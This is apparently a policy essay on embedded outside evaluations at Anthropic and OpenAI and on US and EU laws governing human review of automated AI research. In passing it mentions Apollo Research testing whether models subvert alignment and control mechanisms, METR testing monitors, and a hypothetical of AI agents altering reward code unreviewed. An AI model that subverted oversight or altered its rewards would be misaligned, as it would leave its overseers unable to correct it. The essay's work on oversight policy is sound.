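In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and promised evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that access. Both companies have since begun to act on these pledges, on different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and desks. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others.

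OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
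- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitors again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion about their access. OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the assignment, which is less than employees get.

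Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI also may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that nobody on the team reads the agents' changes to the reward. To publish this under such terms, the assessor would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log showing the same thing. Good records of human involvement would therefore make outside assessors less dependent on the company's consent.

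OpenAI's four assessors have assignments concerning models, tests and monitors, and none is assigned to check whether people understand the research they approve. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is normal practice for security flaws. But a company can't fix reviewers' lack of understanding in a few weeks, so waiting for a fix could delay publication of such a finding indefinitely unless the agreement sets a deadline.

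### American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from using models internally, even unreleased ones, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use.

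The statute doesn't require a person to review research, so approving a training filter in eight minutes doesn't violate it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but it doesn't define meaningful oversight.

If a developer promises in its framework that a qualified person will examine every change to a reward, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This is probably the most direct legal route to meaningful human involvement in the United States today. It also gives companies a reason to promise little, or to write only "appropriate human oversight".

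New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawmakers amended it to follow the text of California's law closely, including on internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Faster reporting helps outsiders learn that oversight has failed, but not how good it was beforehand.

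Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could make developers more likely to keep their promises about human review, because someone outside the company would check. But an auditor who measures a developer against its own framework can't fault it for not doing something it never promised.

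### Why Article 14 doesn't settle the matter

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act seems to provide the rule that the American laws lack. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover much of what real approval requires, although neither demands a measured detection rate.

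The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that writes training code for a laboratory isn't on the list. If an employer later uses the finished model to rank job applicants, Article 14 covers oversight of that ranking, but not the approval of the reward used to train the model.

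Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It separately exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which probably doesn't include a coding agent that its developer also sells. That makes little difference here, since the agent still isn't high-risk, and the first exclusion covers the new model it helps to build until that model is released.

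The Act has other rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable, known as models with systemic risk. These duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals, purely internal use may fall outside them, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. A laboratory that kept its strongest model for its own research could dispute which part of that recital applies.

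Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and lists the level of human oversight as another factor to assess. So a signatory should consider whether weak supervision makes its models more dangerous. The code doesn't specify who must review a training recipe, or how thoroughly.

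| Law | Models used only inside the laboratory | Human review of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered through the developer's framework | Required only if the framework promises it |
| New York RAISE Act | Covered in much the same way | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably covered in much the same way | Probably as in California, with outside audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Disputable before release | Not required; Article 14 doesn't apply |

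### Three proposals

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

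That wait could be valuable for human oversight if someone used it to run comprehension audits. At two a week, the pace in Bodkin and colleagues' pilot, there would be time for 17 to 25 audits, enough to expose widespread gaps in understanding. Unless the law required such audits, staff could spend the 90 days on other work and begin the next project understanding no more than before.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious about new powers. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations that they expect to be useful even if the risks prove small. They want Congress to require incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. They would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year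 and have it write guidelines on rapid improvements in AI.

Fist and colleagues would slow automated research only if a company crossed a risk threshold. The government would first identify which activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to other work, such as making automation safer. None of the 23 headline recommendations requires human review, but a threshold could depend on it. For example, a laboratory might have to slow down if its reviewers caught fewer than half of the defects that outsiders had planted.

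Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to secure them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find good methods. The government would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licences. Private regulators could probably be faster than a government agency at recruiting people who understand training code, and they could revise a test for reviewers as soon as agents changed. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies required to hire a regulator.

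Amodei's plan offers the most direct access, the Institute for Progress's plan carries the least risk of overreach, and licensing addresses the shortage of expertise. The three could work together, but all would still need a definition of adequate human review. The simplest definition to enforce would be based on published detection and false alarm rates from tests using defects that the laboratory didn't choose.

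### The case against

Some objections are about cost. The fee is relatively small, since a $1 million audit is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Staff time and delayed releases would cost more. The revenue threshold spares small companies the strictest duties, but a well-funded start-up with few sales could also avoid them while automating its research completely.

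Secrecy is harder to deal with. Every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Restricting access reduces that risk but leaves the public with conclusions it can't check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic option would be to show a regulator the redacted evidence in a confidential report.

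David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is fair, because established companies can shape rules to suit their own practices and can afford to comply with them. Some support for audits also comes from people who might conduct them, since *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These interests are a reason to let people outside the industry set the standard, though they don't make the proposals wrong. Fist and colleagues also worry that a government could misuse a regulatory apparatus once it exists.

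The most familiar problem is that auditors may depend on the companies they audit, and there is good experimental evidence on this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in Gujarat, India, which chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Many auditors falsely reported that factories met the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less.

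AI auditing has only part of this protection. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs the company's permission, and evaluators who embarrass a company may not be invited back. A possible acquisition can also complicate an assessor's independence. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion.

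A law could guarantee auditors access and require that they be paid from a common fund. Assigning them at random would be harder because few organisations have the expertise, but a regulator could still choose the auditor and have a second group of auditors recheck some of the work. To check human involvement, the second group could replay a few of the same reviews from the log, or question the audited team about a different contribution.
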